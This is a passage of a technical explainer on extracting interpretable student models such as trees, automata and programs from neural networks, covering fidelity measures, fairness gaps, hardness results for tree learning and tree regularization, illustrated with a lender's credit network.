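Their result on parity shows that approximate equivalence checks can mislead. In two of three runs, the method returned the correct two-state machine, even though the transformers had not learned parity. On strings of 100 symbols, the transformers made their first mistake after about 17 symbols on average, and over the last ten positions the extracted machines agreed with them only 49.6% of the time, no better than guessing. The check had apparently covered only short strings, on which the transformer was still right. Someone who saw only the extracted machine would have concluded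 that the transformer could compute parity at any length.

In another experiment, the method exposed a flaw in the training. Adriaensen and Maene trained transformers only on strings that belong to a language, such as strings made entirely of 1s. The extracted machines matched these transformers perfectly but lacked the state that rejects a string once a 0 appears. The transformers had not learned this state because their training data contained no strings to reject.

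L* also needs a short list of possible input symbols, because it tests each one in every state. Many recurrent networks take numerical inputs, such as sensor readings, that have too many possible values to list. Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025), in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, handle these inputs with lattice automata, a more general type of automaton, which they learn from recorded runs of the network without queries.

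### Programs from a transformer's weights

Newer work on transformers often uses the weights as well as the outputs. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, convert small transformers into programs in a language whose operations mirror a transformer's. They first rewrite the whole transformer as a program, which is exact if its normalization steps can be replaced with linear ones. They then delete every part that makes little difference to the output and, where possible, replace the remaining tables of numbers with simple named operations.

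The full program for a four-layer transformer that finds the most frequent character in a string would have had 16,201,616 lines. Pruning left three lines, which count the characters and output the most frequent one. Another program checks brackets nested up to four deep. It compares the shares of opening and closing brackets so far, and allows the string to end only if the two shares are equal.

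The method succeeded only on transformers that still worked on strings longer than those in their training data. It found short programs for all eight such transformers on algorithmic tasks and for nine of 14 on formal languages, and it failed on all six tasks where the transformer did not work on longer strings. Huang and colleagues counted a program as a success if it reproduced the transformer's complete output on at least 90% of sampled inputs, so a property proved for the program might not hold for the transformer. They think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program, though it might contain short programs for particular tasks.

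A language model can serve as the teacher for a narrow task. *CEDAR* (2026) describes a system that learns an automaton for carrying out an instruction, with a language model answering the membership queries. The model's answers can be wrong or inconsistent, so the system reconciles repeated answers and then tests the automaton by acting on it. If the automaton signals success but the goal is not met, or if it runs out of ways to proceed, the failed attempt becomes a counterexample. Learning stops when a run succeeds within a fixed budget. Because the system checks the automaton against the environment rather than the language model, the automaton can end up more reliable than the model, but it is not a description of the model.

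## Measuring fidelity and reading the score

Suppose a lender's network rejects 100 of 1,000 applicants. A student model that approves everyone agrees with the network on the other 900, so its fidelity is 90%, but it misses every rejection. Someone who saw only the score could easily mistake the student for a good description of the network.

The 90% score, like TREPAN's scores of 85.7% to 95.9%, measures only how often the two models predict the same class. A very common class can inflate the score, so it is best to calculate agreement separately for each class the network predicts. The table compares the student that approves everyone with a small tree that rejects 120 applicants, including 60 of the 100 the network rejects.

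| | Approves everyone | Small tree |
|---|---|---|
| Overall agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement on the network's 900 approvals | 100% | 93% |
| Agreement on the network's 100 rejections | 0% | 60% |

Only the tree contains any information about rejections, but the overall figure is the same for both.

### Measures for scores and probabilities

Agreement on classes doesn't measure how far apart the two models' probabilities are. If the network gives an applicant a 0.51 chance of repaying and the student gives 0.49, their predicted classes differ even though their probabilities are close. If the network gives 0.99 and the student 0.51, their predicted classes match despite a large gap in probability. The squared difference between the probabilities is 0.0004 in the first case and 0.23 in the second.

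Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, report agreement together with a measure called the KL divergence:

KL = Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ)

Here pₖ is the network's probability for class k and qₖ is the student's. The result is zero when all the probabilities match. It is 0.0008 for the near-agreement above and 0.62 for the large gap.

When the network outputs a number, such as a price or a grade, researchers often report the share of its variance that the student explains:

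R² = 1 − (average of (f − g)²) / (variance of f)

Here f is the network's output and g is the student's. A student that always predicts the network's average output scores 0, and a perfect copy scores 1. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) describes a student that imitated a language model's assessments of writing, with R² between 0.81 and 0.95. That leaves 5% to 19% of the variance unexplained. The typical mismatch is √(1 − R²) times the standard deviation of the network's outputs, which here is 22% to 44% of that standard deviation. The student was a large collection of decision trees, and simpler summaries of the same text features matched the language model less well.

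R² also depends on how much the network's outputs vary. Suppose the student's probabilities are typically off by 0.1. If the network's probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.3, R² is 0.89. In a group of similar applicants where the standard deviation is only 0.12, the same mismatch gives an R² of 0.31. It therefore helps to report the mismatch in the original units as well.

A local student can have a low average error over the neighbourhood and still be wrong about the case it is meant to explain. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) found that LIME sometimes had a lower average error than their own method but failed to reproduce the model's output for the original case. Their method requires an exact match on that case. They also measure how often an explanation would mislead someone who relied on it. In their example, the explanation for an approved applicant lists an income of at least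 65,000 and debt of at most 30% of income. If the model refuses 2% of the applicants who meet both conditions, the explanation's error is 2%. Most applicants would find this error rate easier to understand than an R².

### Agreement within groups of people

*The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared fidelity between groups defined by sex or race. It tested both local and global students on data about incomes, bar exams, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. Fidelity for disadvantaged groups was up to 21% below the overall average. Balancing the groups in the student's training data, or giving more weight to groups with a poor fit, could narrow the gaps but did not close them.

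Even if a student agrees with the network equally often in every group, it may not show whether the network treats the groups alike. Suppose there are 100 applicants in each of two groups, and the network approves 70 in group A and 60 in group B. In group A, the student approves five people the network rejected and rejects five the network approved. In group B, it approves ten people the network rejected and agrees on the rest. Agreement is 90% in both groups, but the student approves 70 people in each, so the network's ten-point gap has disappeared.

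Balagopalan and colleagues proved the general relation. Count a case as +1 if the student approves someone whom the network rejects, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 if they agree. Then

student's approval gap − network's approval gap = average count in A − average count in B

In the example, both sides equal −0.10. An auditor who uses a student to look for discrimination therefore needs to know the direction of the mismatches in each group as well as their number.

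### Why higher fidelity may not bring higher accuracy

Two accurate models must agree on many cases even if neither was trained to imitate the other. Stanton and colleagues give the example of three independent models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The 75% and 95% models are both right on at least 70% of cases, so they agree on at least that many. The 55% model can agree with the 95% model on at most 60%. The first pair agrees more only because the 75% model is more accurate than the 55% model.

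To separate imitation from accuracy, Stanton and colleagues trained additional students on a different teacher and measured how often they agreed with the original one. These students often agreed with it nearly as much as its own students did. A lender can make a simpler comparison by fitting a tree directly to past outcomes. If that tree matches the network on 91% of applicants and the distilled tree matches it on 93%, training on the network's labels has added only two percentage points of agreement.

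In another experiment, Stanton and colleagues used a teacher and a student of identical design to classify small pictures into 100 categories. When they added artificial pictures labelled by the teacher to the student's training data, the student agreed with the teacher more often on test pictures but became less accurate. With few artificial pictures, the student had been more accurate than the teacher, and it lost this advantage as it became more like the teacher. When the teacher was instead a group of three networks, which was more accurate than the student, the extra pictures increased agreement and slightly improved the student's accuracy.

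Imitating the teacher more closely is most likely to help when the teacher is clearly better than the student. Even then, the student that matched its teacher most closely was not always the most accurate. When the teacher was a group of networks, though, that student always had the most reliable probabilities.

The student with the teacher's design could in principle have matched it perfectly, but the two agreed on fewer than 80% of test pictures. In a related test with smaller networks, the student agreed with the teacher on only 83.3% of even its training pictures after 5,000 passes through the data. A student whose initial weights were close enough to the teacher's final ones reached almost 100%. A low fidelity score can therefore come from the training procedure and does not prove that the student is too small.

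Yaşar (2026), in *Student Capacity Moderates Knowledge Distillation Effectiveness*, found almost no relation between agreement and improvements in accuracy. The study tested four teacher-student pairs and two distillation methods on pictures in ten categories. Agreement stayed between 95.3% and 95.5%, while the change in accuracy compared with ordinary training ranged from −0.08 to +0.21 percentage points. None of these small changes is statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, so the differences between them may be mostly chance. The flat agreement is also hard to interpret without a comparable figure for students trained without a teacher, because any student and teacher that are each about 95% accurate must agree on at least roughly 90% of the pictures.

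The students in both studies were neural networks. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) tested a readable student, a weighted sum of the inputs, on California house prices. He trained a network on areas in the middle 80% of incomes, fitted the student to the network's predictions, and tested both models in those areas and in the remaining ones.

| Areas | Fidelity (R²) | Network's error | Student's error |
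|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% of incomes | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

Fidelity is about the same in middle-income and high-income areas, but the student is much less accurate than the network in middle-income areas and more accurate than the network in high-income ones. Eshbaugh attributes the low fidelity in the poorest areas to the network behaving in more complicated ways there. A narrower range of predicted prices would also lower R², and the student's accuracy was closer to the network's in the poorest areas than in middle-income ones.

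Eshbaugh's results on medical insurance costs look even more striking, but they are hard to accept as they stand. The student, a weighted sum, explained 92% of the variance in the network's predictions but only 67% of the variance in the true costs. The network explained 87% of the true variance, and a weighted sum fitted directly to the costs explained 78%. If both weighted sums were the best possible on the same data, the 11-point difference between them would come entirely from errors in the network's predictions that a further weighted sum could correct. Adding that correction would raise the network's R² from 0.87 to 0.98. A well-trained network should not have such large errors that are so easy to correct, so part of the difference probably comes from how Eshbaugh fitted or tested the models.

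### Equally faithful students with different explanations

Two trees can match a network's predictions equally often but split the data differently. *Approximation Trees* (Zhou, Zhou and Hooker, 2018) studied how much the choice of artificial records affects an extracted tree. The teachers were random forests (collections of decision trees) with five input variables. The extracted trees were five levels deep and agreed with their teachers on about 95% of new cases. Raising the limit on artificial records from 10,000 per split to a million hardly changed this figure, but it made the trees much more repeatable. When Zhou and colleagues extracted 100 trees from a single forest, all 100 had the same structure only with the limit of a million.

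So many records are necessary when two candidate questions separate the classes almost equally well, because a small sample can then favour either one by chance. At each split, the program of Zhou and colleagues estimates the probability p that a new batch of records would reverse the ranking of the leading questions. If p is above a chosen limit α, the program increases the number of records from n to about

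n × (z_α / z_p)²

Here z_p is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. If the estimated chance of reversal is 30% with 10,000 records, the program needs about 60,000 records to reduce it to a limit of 10%. Halving the true difference between two questions quadruples the number of records needed to tell them apart.

Consistent results can be harder to get with real data. Zhou and colleagues also used data from 836 patients who had answered an 88-question survey about depression. They extracted trees that used at most five questions and agreed with the teacher about 90% of the time. Even with up to 500,000 artificial records per split, the most common tree appeared in only 86 of 100 runs. These tests also kept the teacher fixed, and training it on different patients could have produced a different tree.

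*Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (Lu and Lee, 2025) proves that each split settles on a single best question as the number of artificial records grows. The proof assumes that there is one best question, the program chooses questions one at a time, and the records are spread evenly over the range of each variable. Evenly spread records include many impossible applicants, so a tree can be stable and still describe the network's behaviour on unrealistic inputs.

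They also propose a way to measure stability when records are limited. The program repeats the search for each question with new records, counts how often it picks each variable, and measures how much the threshold varies. If it picks income in 95 of 100 searches, with thresholds between 29,000 and 31,000, a reader can be fairly confident in the question. If it picks income 52 times and debt 48 times, the choice is nearly random. A small change near the top of a tree can produce large changes further down, so the lower questions are usually the least stable.

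Instability matters most when the network still makes the lending decisions, because an unstable question may then reflect only which artificial records the program happened to draw.

Two models can also produce matching outputs while responding to different parts of the input. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, compared eleven language models on yes-or-no questions about short texts. They deleted one sentence at a time and recorded how each model's confidence changed. For the typical pair of models, the squared correlation was 0.72 between their original answers but only 0.45 between their responses to the deletions. Part of the agreement on answers arose because both models were often right. These models were trained separately, not as teacher and student, but the same test works for distillation. A lender can change one detail of an application and check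 whether the network's and the student's scores change together.

An overall score can also hide the loss of a particular skill. *What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) compared the language model GPT-2 with DistilGPT-2, a student with half as many layers. In sentences where one of two people gives something to the other, GPT-2 identified the recipient 94.8% of the time and the student only 35.2%. On a task about which of two years is later, GPT-2 scored 94.0% and the student 87.3%, but the student made the comparison in a much earlier layer. The student was clearly worse than its teacher on general measures of text prediction, but a reader could not tell from those measures that one skill had collapsed and the other had mostly survived.

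A description with high fidelity can even be misleading by design, because whoever publishes it can choose among equally faithful students.

### Rudin's objection

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that separate explanations of opaque models "must be wrong". An explanation that matched the model in every case could replace it, so an explanation that is still used alongside the model must misdescribe it somewhere. If an explanation is right 90% of the time, a person who cannot tell which cases are wrong has no good reason to trust it in any of them.

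Rudin adds that a simple model may use different variables from the original even when their predictions match almost perfectly. For example, the news organization ProPublica fitted a simple model to scores from COMPAS, which predicts reoffending. The simple model included race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a model that uses race can match the scores even if COMPAS never considers it. Rudin would call such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. For important decisions, she recommends fitting an interpretable model from the start, and notes that a three-rule model using only age and past crimes predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS.

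Rudin is right that a student that matches the network perfectly makes the network unnecessary, but the network may still have been needed to train that student. Zhou and colleagues argue this for trees, because the teacher can provide unlimited labels, which make the choice of question at each split far more stable than the original data does. Craven and Shavlik's extracted trees were also more accurate than trees fitted directly to the data. A lender with a perfect student should follow Rudin's recommendation and let the readable model make the decisions.

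When the match is imperfect, the lender can find many of the wrong explanations by running both models on the applicant. If they disagree, the lender should not give the student's rule as the reason. This check catches the cases that make up Rudin's 10%, but not cases where both models reach the same answer for different reasons, as in her COMPAS example. Those cases are therefore the more serious problem for anyone explaining an individual decision.

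Partial descriptions are more useful for finding faults. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) points out that people can only explain existing or inaccessible systems after the fact, and that developers use such explanations to inspect and debug their models. For example, the extracted tree exposed how the diabetes model treated patients with unrelated conditions. The researchers confirmed the pattern in the model itself, so the finding did not depend on the tree matching the model everywhere.

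*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) replies that scientific models are also approximations, and that an approximation is useful if people state where it applies and test its predictions. It adds that an interpretable model fitted to data simplifies the world just as a student simplifies a network. This comparison misses part of Rudin's point. If a lender uses an interpretable model to make its decisions, the model may be wrong about who will repay, but it describes exactly how the lender decides. A student that only describes the lender's network can be wrong about how the lender decides as well as about who will repay.

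Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, argue that approximate explanations can help doctors predict how a system will respond to different inputs and judge when to overrule it. They cite a study in which radiologists working with an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions when heat maps highlighted influential parts of the X-ray. They acknowledge other studies in which explanations increased people's over-reliance on a system or made their joint decisions worse. The radiology study tested heat maps, so it shows that an imperfect explanation can help, but it doesn't show that a distilled student, such as a small tree or a set of curves, will.

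### What a fidelity report should state

Anyone who publishes a student as a description of a network should state the test inputs, the fidelity measure, the results for each class and group, and how much the student changes when the procedure is repeated. The table gives an invented example for a lender's decision tree.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Inputs | 2,000 recent applications that played no part in fitting the tree |
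| Overall agreement | 93%, compared with 90% for approving everyone and 91% for a tree fitted to past outcomes |
| Agreement by class | 96% of the network's 1,800 approvals and 66% of its 200 rejections |
| Agreement by group | 84% for the 300 applicants under 25. The tree approves 40 of them whom the network rejects, and rejects 8 whom the network approves |
| Stability | Of 20 trees grown with new artificial records, 19 have the same first question and 8 have the same structure throughout |

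Reporting only the overall figure of 93% would hide that the tree misses a third of the rejections and overstates the approval rate of applicants under 25 by about 11 percentage points. The 66% figure for rejections has a margin of error of about 7 points either way because it is based on only 200 cases. The tree's first question probably reflects the network's behaviour reliably, but the lender should not present the lower questions as the network's reasons without further tests.

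For local students, *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends defining the neighbourhood and stating the share of test cases with an acceptable fit. It also recommends reporting where local and global students disagree and marking the regions where the global student is unreliable. For the lender, applicants under 25 would be one such region.

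## Why a simple student often cannot match the network

A tree that matches a network on 93% of applicants may be the best tree of its size. If so, the lender needs a larger tree or another kind of student. But the program may have failed to find a better tree of the same size, in which case the lender needs a better search.

### Functions that no small tree can compute

The *parity* of a list of bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. A decision tree that computes the parity of ten bits needs 1,024 leaves. If a path reached a leaf after testing only nine bits, flipping the tenth would change the parity but not the leaf, so the tree would be wrong for one of the two values. Every path must therefore test all ten bits, and there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such paths. Better labels, more queries or a better training algorithm cannot reduce that number.

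A small tree cannot approximate parity either. If all 1,024 inputs are equally common, a leaf whose path skips even one variable is right exactly half the time. A tree with 15 questions can have at most eight leaves that test all ten variables, and these cover only 0.8% of the inputs. The tree can therefore agree with the parity function on at most 50.4% of inputs.

A network needs only ten hidden units for the same task. Unit k switches on if at least k inputs are 1, and the output is

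h₁ − h₂ + h₃ − … − h₁₀

With three inputs at 1, the first three units are on and the output is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. Some readable students can also compute parity easily. A two-state automaton does it for strings of any length. But a sum of curves, one per input, loses the interaction completely, and all its curves are flat.

A lender's network is unlikely to compute parity, but ordinary rules can also require large trees. Suppose the network approves anyone who meets at least five of ten conditions. A tree that tests one condition per question needs 461 questions, because it has to keep a separate count along every path. A single m-of-n question of the kind TREPAN uses expresses the same rule.

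### Finding a small tree that exists

Even when a small tree matches the network perfectly, a program may be unable to find it in a reasonable time. *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard* (Koch, Strassle and Tan, 2023) proves this for the following task. Some tree with s questions computes a function f of n yes-or-no variables, where s is at most proportional to n. A program can query f on any input and draw random examples from a distribution D. It must return a tree with at most s questions that disagrees with f on at most a constant share ε of the inputs from D.

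*NP-hard* means that a fast program for this task would give fast programs for a large family of difficult problems. One of these is SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of the variables makes a logical formula true. Nobody has found a fast program that always solves SAT, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

The proof starts from *vertex cover*, another problem in this family. A graph is a set of points with lines, called edges, between some of them. A vertex cover is a set of points that includes at least one end of every edge. If A, B, C and D are in a row with edges AB, BC and CD, then B and C form a cover, but no single point does. Finding the smallest cover of a large graph is hard.

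Koch and colleagues turn a graph into a function called IsEdge, with one input per point. The output is 1 only if exactly two points are on and an edge joins them. The size of a tree for IsEdge depends on the size of the cover:

1. Follow the tree's path for the input with every point off. It ends in a leaf that predicts 0.
2. Suppose the points on this path miss an edge. Turning on that edge's two ends leads to the same leaf, although the output should now be 1. In the example, a path that tests only A and B fails on CD. The points on the path must therefore form a vertex cover.
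3. The rest of the tree needs at least one more question per edge. If the smallest cover has k points and the graph has m edges, the tree has at least k + m questions.
4. Conversely, a cover with k points can be turned into a tree with at most k + m + mn questions.

The term mn is large enough to hide the difference between a small cover and a slightly larger one. Koch and colleagues therefore add more blocks of inputs to the function, which multiply k + m but leave mn unchanged. Finding the smallest tree would then show whether the graph has a small cover. Finally, they choose a distribution concentrated on a small set of troublesome inputs, so that even a tree with some errors has to be large.

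Earlier proofs, from 1988 onward, covered only programs that learn from random examples. In those proofs, the function contained the solution to a hard problem, so a program that could query the function could find the solution by turning on one variable at a time. IsEdge depends only on the graph's edges, so anyone with the graph can answer every query without knowing a small cover.

The theorem holds even if the program receives a full description of f and D, and even if that description is itself a decision tree. The obstacle is therefore a lack of computing time rather than information, so more queries don't remove it, and in general neither does access to the network's weights.

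A simple exhaustive method takes time exponential in n, the number of variables. Koch and colleagues consider it essentially optimal if SAT also takes exponential time. However, their proof turns a formula with m variables into a tree problem with roughly m² variables, so it does not rule out a method that takes time exponential only in the square root of n.

### Allowing a larger tree

A lender might accept a tree with twice as many questions as necessary. Koch, Strassle and Tan (2024), in *Superconstant inapproximability of decision tree learning*, showed that the problem remains NP-hard even if the tree may be larger than the best one by any constant factor, such as 2 or 100. The permitted error ε shrinks as this factor grows.

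Their method uses parity to enlarge a small gap in tree size. Suppose it is hard to tell whether the best tree for a function has size s or 1.1s. The method takes r copies of the function, each with its own inputs, and outputs the parity of their answers. The best tree for this new function has size sʳ or (1.1s)ʳ, so the ratio between the two possible sizes grows from 1.1 to 1.1ʳ. With 25 copies, the larger tree is more than ten times the size of the smaller one.

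Ehrenfeucht and Haussler published an algorithm in 1989 that runs in time n^O(log s), where n is the number of variables and s is the size of the best tree. This is much faster than exhaustive search, but the size of the tree it returns can also be about n^O(log s). If n is 20 and s is 16, n^(log₂ s) is 160,000, so the algorithm could return a tree too large to read.

### Why evenly spread inputs are easier

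How hard IsEdge is depends on how often each input occurs. With 20 points there are 1,048,576 possible inputs, and at most 190 of them have an output of 1. If all inputs are equally common, a tree with no questions that always predicts 0 is right at least 99.98% of the time. The proof therefore needs a distribution in which inputs with an output of 1 are common.

Evenly spread inputs help with other functions too, because few of them get far down a tree. Only one input in 1,024 reaches a given leaf ten questions down, so a program can cut off long paths and lose little fidelity. Blanc, Lange, Qiao and Tan used queries to find trees under this assumption in *Properly learning decision trees in almost polynomial time* (2021). If s grows no faster than a power of n, their running time is

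n^O(log log n)

The exponent grows very slowly. As n increases from a thousand to a million, log₂ log₂ n rises from 3.3 to 4.3, while log₂ n, which appears in the exponent of older methods, doubles from 10 to 20. The method also works when no small tree matches the network exactly. *Open Problem* (2022), by the same researchers, poses the then-unanswered question of whether a fully polynomial method exists.

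Loan records are not evenly spread, and evenly spread artificial records would include many impossible applicants. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) describes a method that first tests whether the inputs are close enough to evenly spread for its guarantee to hold, but loan records would probably fail this test. The method is also slower, with a running time of about (n/ε)^O(log(s/ε)).

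### What a program can gain from the weights

Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, studies how much easier extraction becomes when a program can read the network. In *PAC-distillation*, the program receives the network f, including its weights, and unlabelled records from an unknown distribution. It has to return a student g such that

probability that (share of inputs with g(x) ≠ f(x)) ≤ ε is at least 1 − δ

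PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", where ε is the permitted disagreement and δ the permitted chance of failure. In ordinary PAC learning, the program receives labelled records but not the function that produced the labels.

Queries alone are sometimes enough to learn a network's function. Suppose a network has 100 yes-or-no inputs but its output depends on only five of them. Researchers conjecture that learning such a function from noisy random examples takes at least about 100⁵, or ten billion, steps. A program that can query the network can start from two inputs with different outputs and repeatedly halve the set of variables on which they differ, until it finds a variable that changes the output. It can find all five variables this way and then record the output for each of their 32 combinations. Ignoring constant factors, this takes roughly 200 queries for a 1% chance of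 failure.

For trees, Boix-Adserà adds an assumption about the network's hidden layers, called the *linear representation hypothesis*. Let φ(x) be the list of activity levels of all the hidden units for input x. For every path S that starts at the top of the tree, there must be weights w, of limited size, such that

w · φ(x) = 1 if x satisfies every condition on S, and 0 otherwise

Suppose the network has learned a tree that first tests income and then missed payments. Some weighted sum of the network's hidden activity must be 1 for applicants with a low income and two missed payments, and 0 for everyone else. This weighted sum resembles the concept vectors for "striped" or "wooden", except that the concepts here are the tree's intermediate steps.

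The extraction program looks for these steps one level at a time:

1. List every path with a single condition, such as "x₁ is 1" or "x₁ is 0".
2. For each path, fit a weighted sum of the hidden activity and check whether it reproduces the path. Discard the paths that fail.
3. Extend each remaining path by every possible condition, and return to step 2 until the paths are long enough.
4. Build the tree that best matches the network, using only paths from the search.

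The search stays manageable because hidden activity of limited size can represent, with small weights, only a limited number of paths. For evenly spread inputs, the running time is polynomial in the number of variables, the tree's size and the size of the network's representation. For other inputs, the running time also grows with 2ʳ, where r is the tree's depth. This doesn't conflict with the hardness theorem, because the trees in that proof have very long paths. The theorem also makes no assumption about hidden layers.

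Boix-Adserà tested the method on networks trained to reproduce random trees with 100 yes-or-no variables. For each of five trees of depth five, the program checked about 539,000 paths, or 0.02% of the possible ones. Four of the extracted trees were right on practically all inputs, and the fifth was right on 97%. When the program kept only ten paths at each level, accuracy fell to between 69% and 81%.

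These networks learned from data that a small tree generated, so the tests show that the assumption can hold under favourable conditions. A network trained on loan data may not contain a small tree to extract. *Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) applies the same framework to networks that solve problems on graphs, but its students are also neural networks.

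### How many records the student needs

*Perfect distillation* is possible if, for every permitted network and any distribution of inputs, a program with enough records can find a student that is as close to the network as required. Boix-Adserà proved that the number of records is then at most

log(1/δ) / ε, rounded up

For 5% disagreement and a 1% chance of failure, this is 4.6 / 0.05, or about 92. The number doesn't depend on how complicated the network or the student is.

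This is because all possible inputs can be put in a list, and for any initial stretch of that list, some student matches the network on all of it. The program draws its records, finds the shortest initial stretch that contains them all, and returns a student that matches the network there. This can fail only if more than 5% of future inputs lie beyond the stretch. The chance that all 92 records miss a region containing more than 5% of inputs is at most 0.95⁹², or about 0.9%. If the number of possible inputs is finite, as with yes-or-no variables, the program needs no records, because some student must match the network everywhere.

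This argument is about the number of records and assumes unlimited computing power. It guarantees that a matching student exists but gives no fast way to find one. When the students are small trees, finding a match is the search problem that Koch and colleagues proved hard.

Readable students seldom match a network perfectly, so a lender usually wants the best imperfect one. Boix-Adserà calls this *agnostic* distillation, and it can require far more data. In his example, the network always outputs 0 and the inputs come in m pairs. Every permitted student outputs 1 for exactly one member of each pair, so it is always wrong about that member. The best student is wrong about the rarer member of each pair, and a program can only learn which one is rarer by collecting records. For ε up to 0.01, it needs at least

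m / (20,000 ε²)

records, even if it can fail half the time. With a million pairs and ε = 0.01, that is 500,000 records. Under perfect distillation, the same ε and δ would require only 70. The extra records provide information about the distribution of inputs, since the program already knows everything about the network.

Small trees need fewer records than this example. The number needed for the best tree grows at most in proportion to about s log n / ε². But halving ε can still quadruple that number, whereas it only doubles the number for perfect distillation.

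### Which limits appear in practice

None of these results proves that a particular lender's network is hard to copy. The minimum of 1,024 leaves is proven only for parity. The hardness theorems assume that the problems in NP have no fast solution, and they concern the worst functions and distributions. The large data requirement for agnostic distillation also comes from a specially constructed example. Typical trees may be much easier to find. *Decision trees are PAC-learnable from most product distributions* (2008) cites a proof that a program can usually recover random trees of modest depth from evenly spread examples.

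*Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization* (Schaaf, Huber and Maucher, 2019) reports that simply fitting a tree to a trained network usually gives unsatisfactory accuracy and fidelity. This result doesn't identify the cause, but a lender can investigate it. If adding questions raises fidelity substantially, the original tree was too small. If an optimal-tree solver finds a better tree with the same number of questions, the usual program searched badly. If querying the network more helps, the program had too few records.

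A simple student can fall short of the network for different reasons. Adding artificial records hardly raised the fidelity of Zhou and colleagues' trees, so a shortage of records was not the main limit there. Ghose and Ravindran got a much better tree of the same depth just by choosing different training cases, so the usual tree-building program had searched badly.

### Training the network so that a small tree fits

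If the lender can retrain the network, it can look for one that is easier to copy. Several networks may predict equally well, and a small tree may fit some of them better than others. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, use this idea in *tree regularization*. They train the network to minimize

prediction loss + λ × average path length

To calculate the path length, they fit a tree to the network's current predictions and count how many questions a typical record passes through. A larger λ pushes the network harder to behave like a small tree.

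Training a network requires knowing how a slight change to each weight would affect the loss, but a tree-growing program doesn't provide this. Wu and colleagues therefore train a second, small network to estimate the tree's path length from the main network's weights. They use the slope of this estimate to adjust the main network, and keep retraining the second network as the main network's weights change.

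The first test of tree regularization used 500 points with a curved boundary between two classes and some deliberately wrong labels. Under a strong penalty, the network's boundary became a few horizontal and vertical steps, which a tree can represent exactly. At average path lengths below about five, these networks predicted better than networks with the usual penalties on large weights. *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (2019) describes an artificial test with sequences, in which a weak penalty produced a large tree that was hard to interpret, while a strong one produced a tree with three conditions, consistent with the rule that generated the labels.

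One small tree may still be too restrictive for a whole problem. *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks* (Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2019) divides the inputs into regions, such as patients at different levels of risk, and fits a separate tree in each. Penalizing the sum of the path lengths tends to oversimplify the easy regions and leave the difficult ones complicated, so the preferred version mainly penalizes the regions with the longest paths. The table shows the results on an artificial problem with five regions.

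| Training method | Accuracy | Average path length |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 83.0% | 17.9 |
| Penalty on large weights | 85.5% | 16.1 |
| One tree for all inputs | 84.5% | 6.3 |
| Five trees, penalty on the total | 91.7% | 10.1 |
| Five trees, penalty mainly on the longest paths | 93.1% | 8.2 |

The penalty improved accuracy here because the training data was sparse and noisy and the true pattern was simple. The network without a penalty had learned some of the noise. The single tree had shorter paths, but its accuracy was 8.6 percentage points below that of the best regional version. On four standard data sets, a strong penalty based on a single tree often made the network predict the same class for everyone.

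The regional trees matched their networks on an average of 89% of cases, ranging from 87.6% to 91.0% across six data sets. This figure is for several trees per network and measures only overall agreement. A higher penalty can bring fidelity close to 100%, but it makes the network less accurate. Wu and colleagues consider perfect agreement undesirable because the network should be able to differ from the tree on difficult cases. The remaining 11% is a serious gap for a lender that wants to explain those cases.

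Training is also slower and less reliable. On intensive care data, one pass through the records took 2.4 seconds with an ordinary penalty. Preparing and training the second network took another 27 seconds for a single tree and 46 seconds for five regional trees. Different random starting points led to quite different networks until the researchers made the tree-growing program more consistent and gave the second network more examples.

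Schaaf and colleagues penalise the network's weights directly, so training needs no tree. The penalty favours small weights and discourages units in the same layer from duplicating one another. They report that small trees fitted the resulting networks more closely than they fitted networks trained with other penalties, and that the networks kept their accuracy.

A lender could also skip the network and fit small trees directly to the outcomes. In the original medical and speech tests, such trees were noticeably less accurate than the tree-regularized networks. In the regional study, a doctor compared two trees for high-risk HIV patients, one from a regularized network and one fitted directly to the data. He preferred the first because its questions captured more genetic information about the virus, though this is one doctor's opinion of one pair of trees. Under very strong penalties, the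 networks performed no better than trees fitted directly in each region.

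## What a layperson needs in order to act

Developers and auditors can use a student model that matches the network on most applicants, because they can check what they infer from it against the network. A refused applicant has only one case, and usually wants to know why the network refused it, whether to contest the decision, and what to change before applying again. The student can help answer these questions only if it matches the network on that application and on the altered versions the applicant might submit next.

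### Advice that fails

Suppose a lender's network approves an applicant if

income − debt/2 ≥ 30

with both amounts in thousands. The lender has distilled the network into one rule, "approve if income is at least 40". An applicant with an income of 38 and debts of 24 gets a refusal, reads the rule, and finds a job that pays 40.

| Application | Income | Debt | Network's score | Network | Student |
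|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 38 | 24 | 26 | refuse | refuse |
| After following the rule | 40 | 24 | 28 | refuse | approve |
| Higher raise | 42 | 24 | 30 | approve | approve |
| Less debt | 38 | 16 | 30 | approve | refuse |

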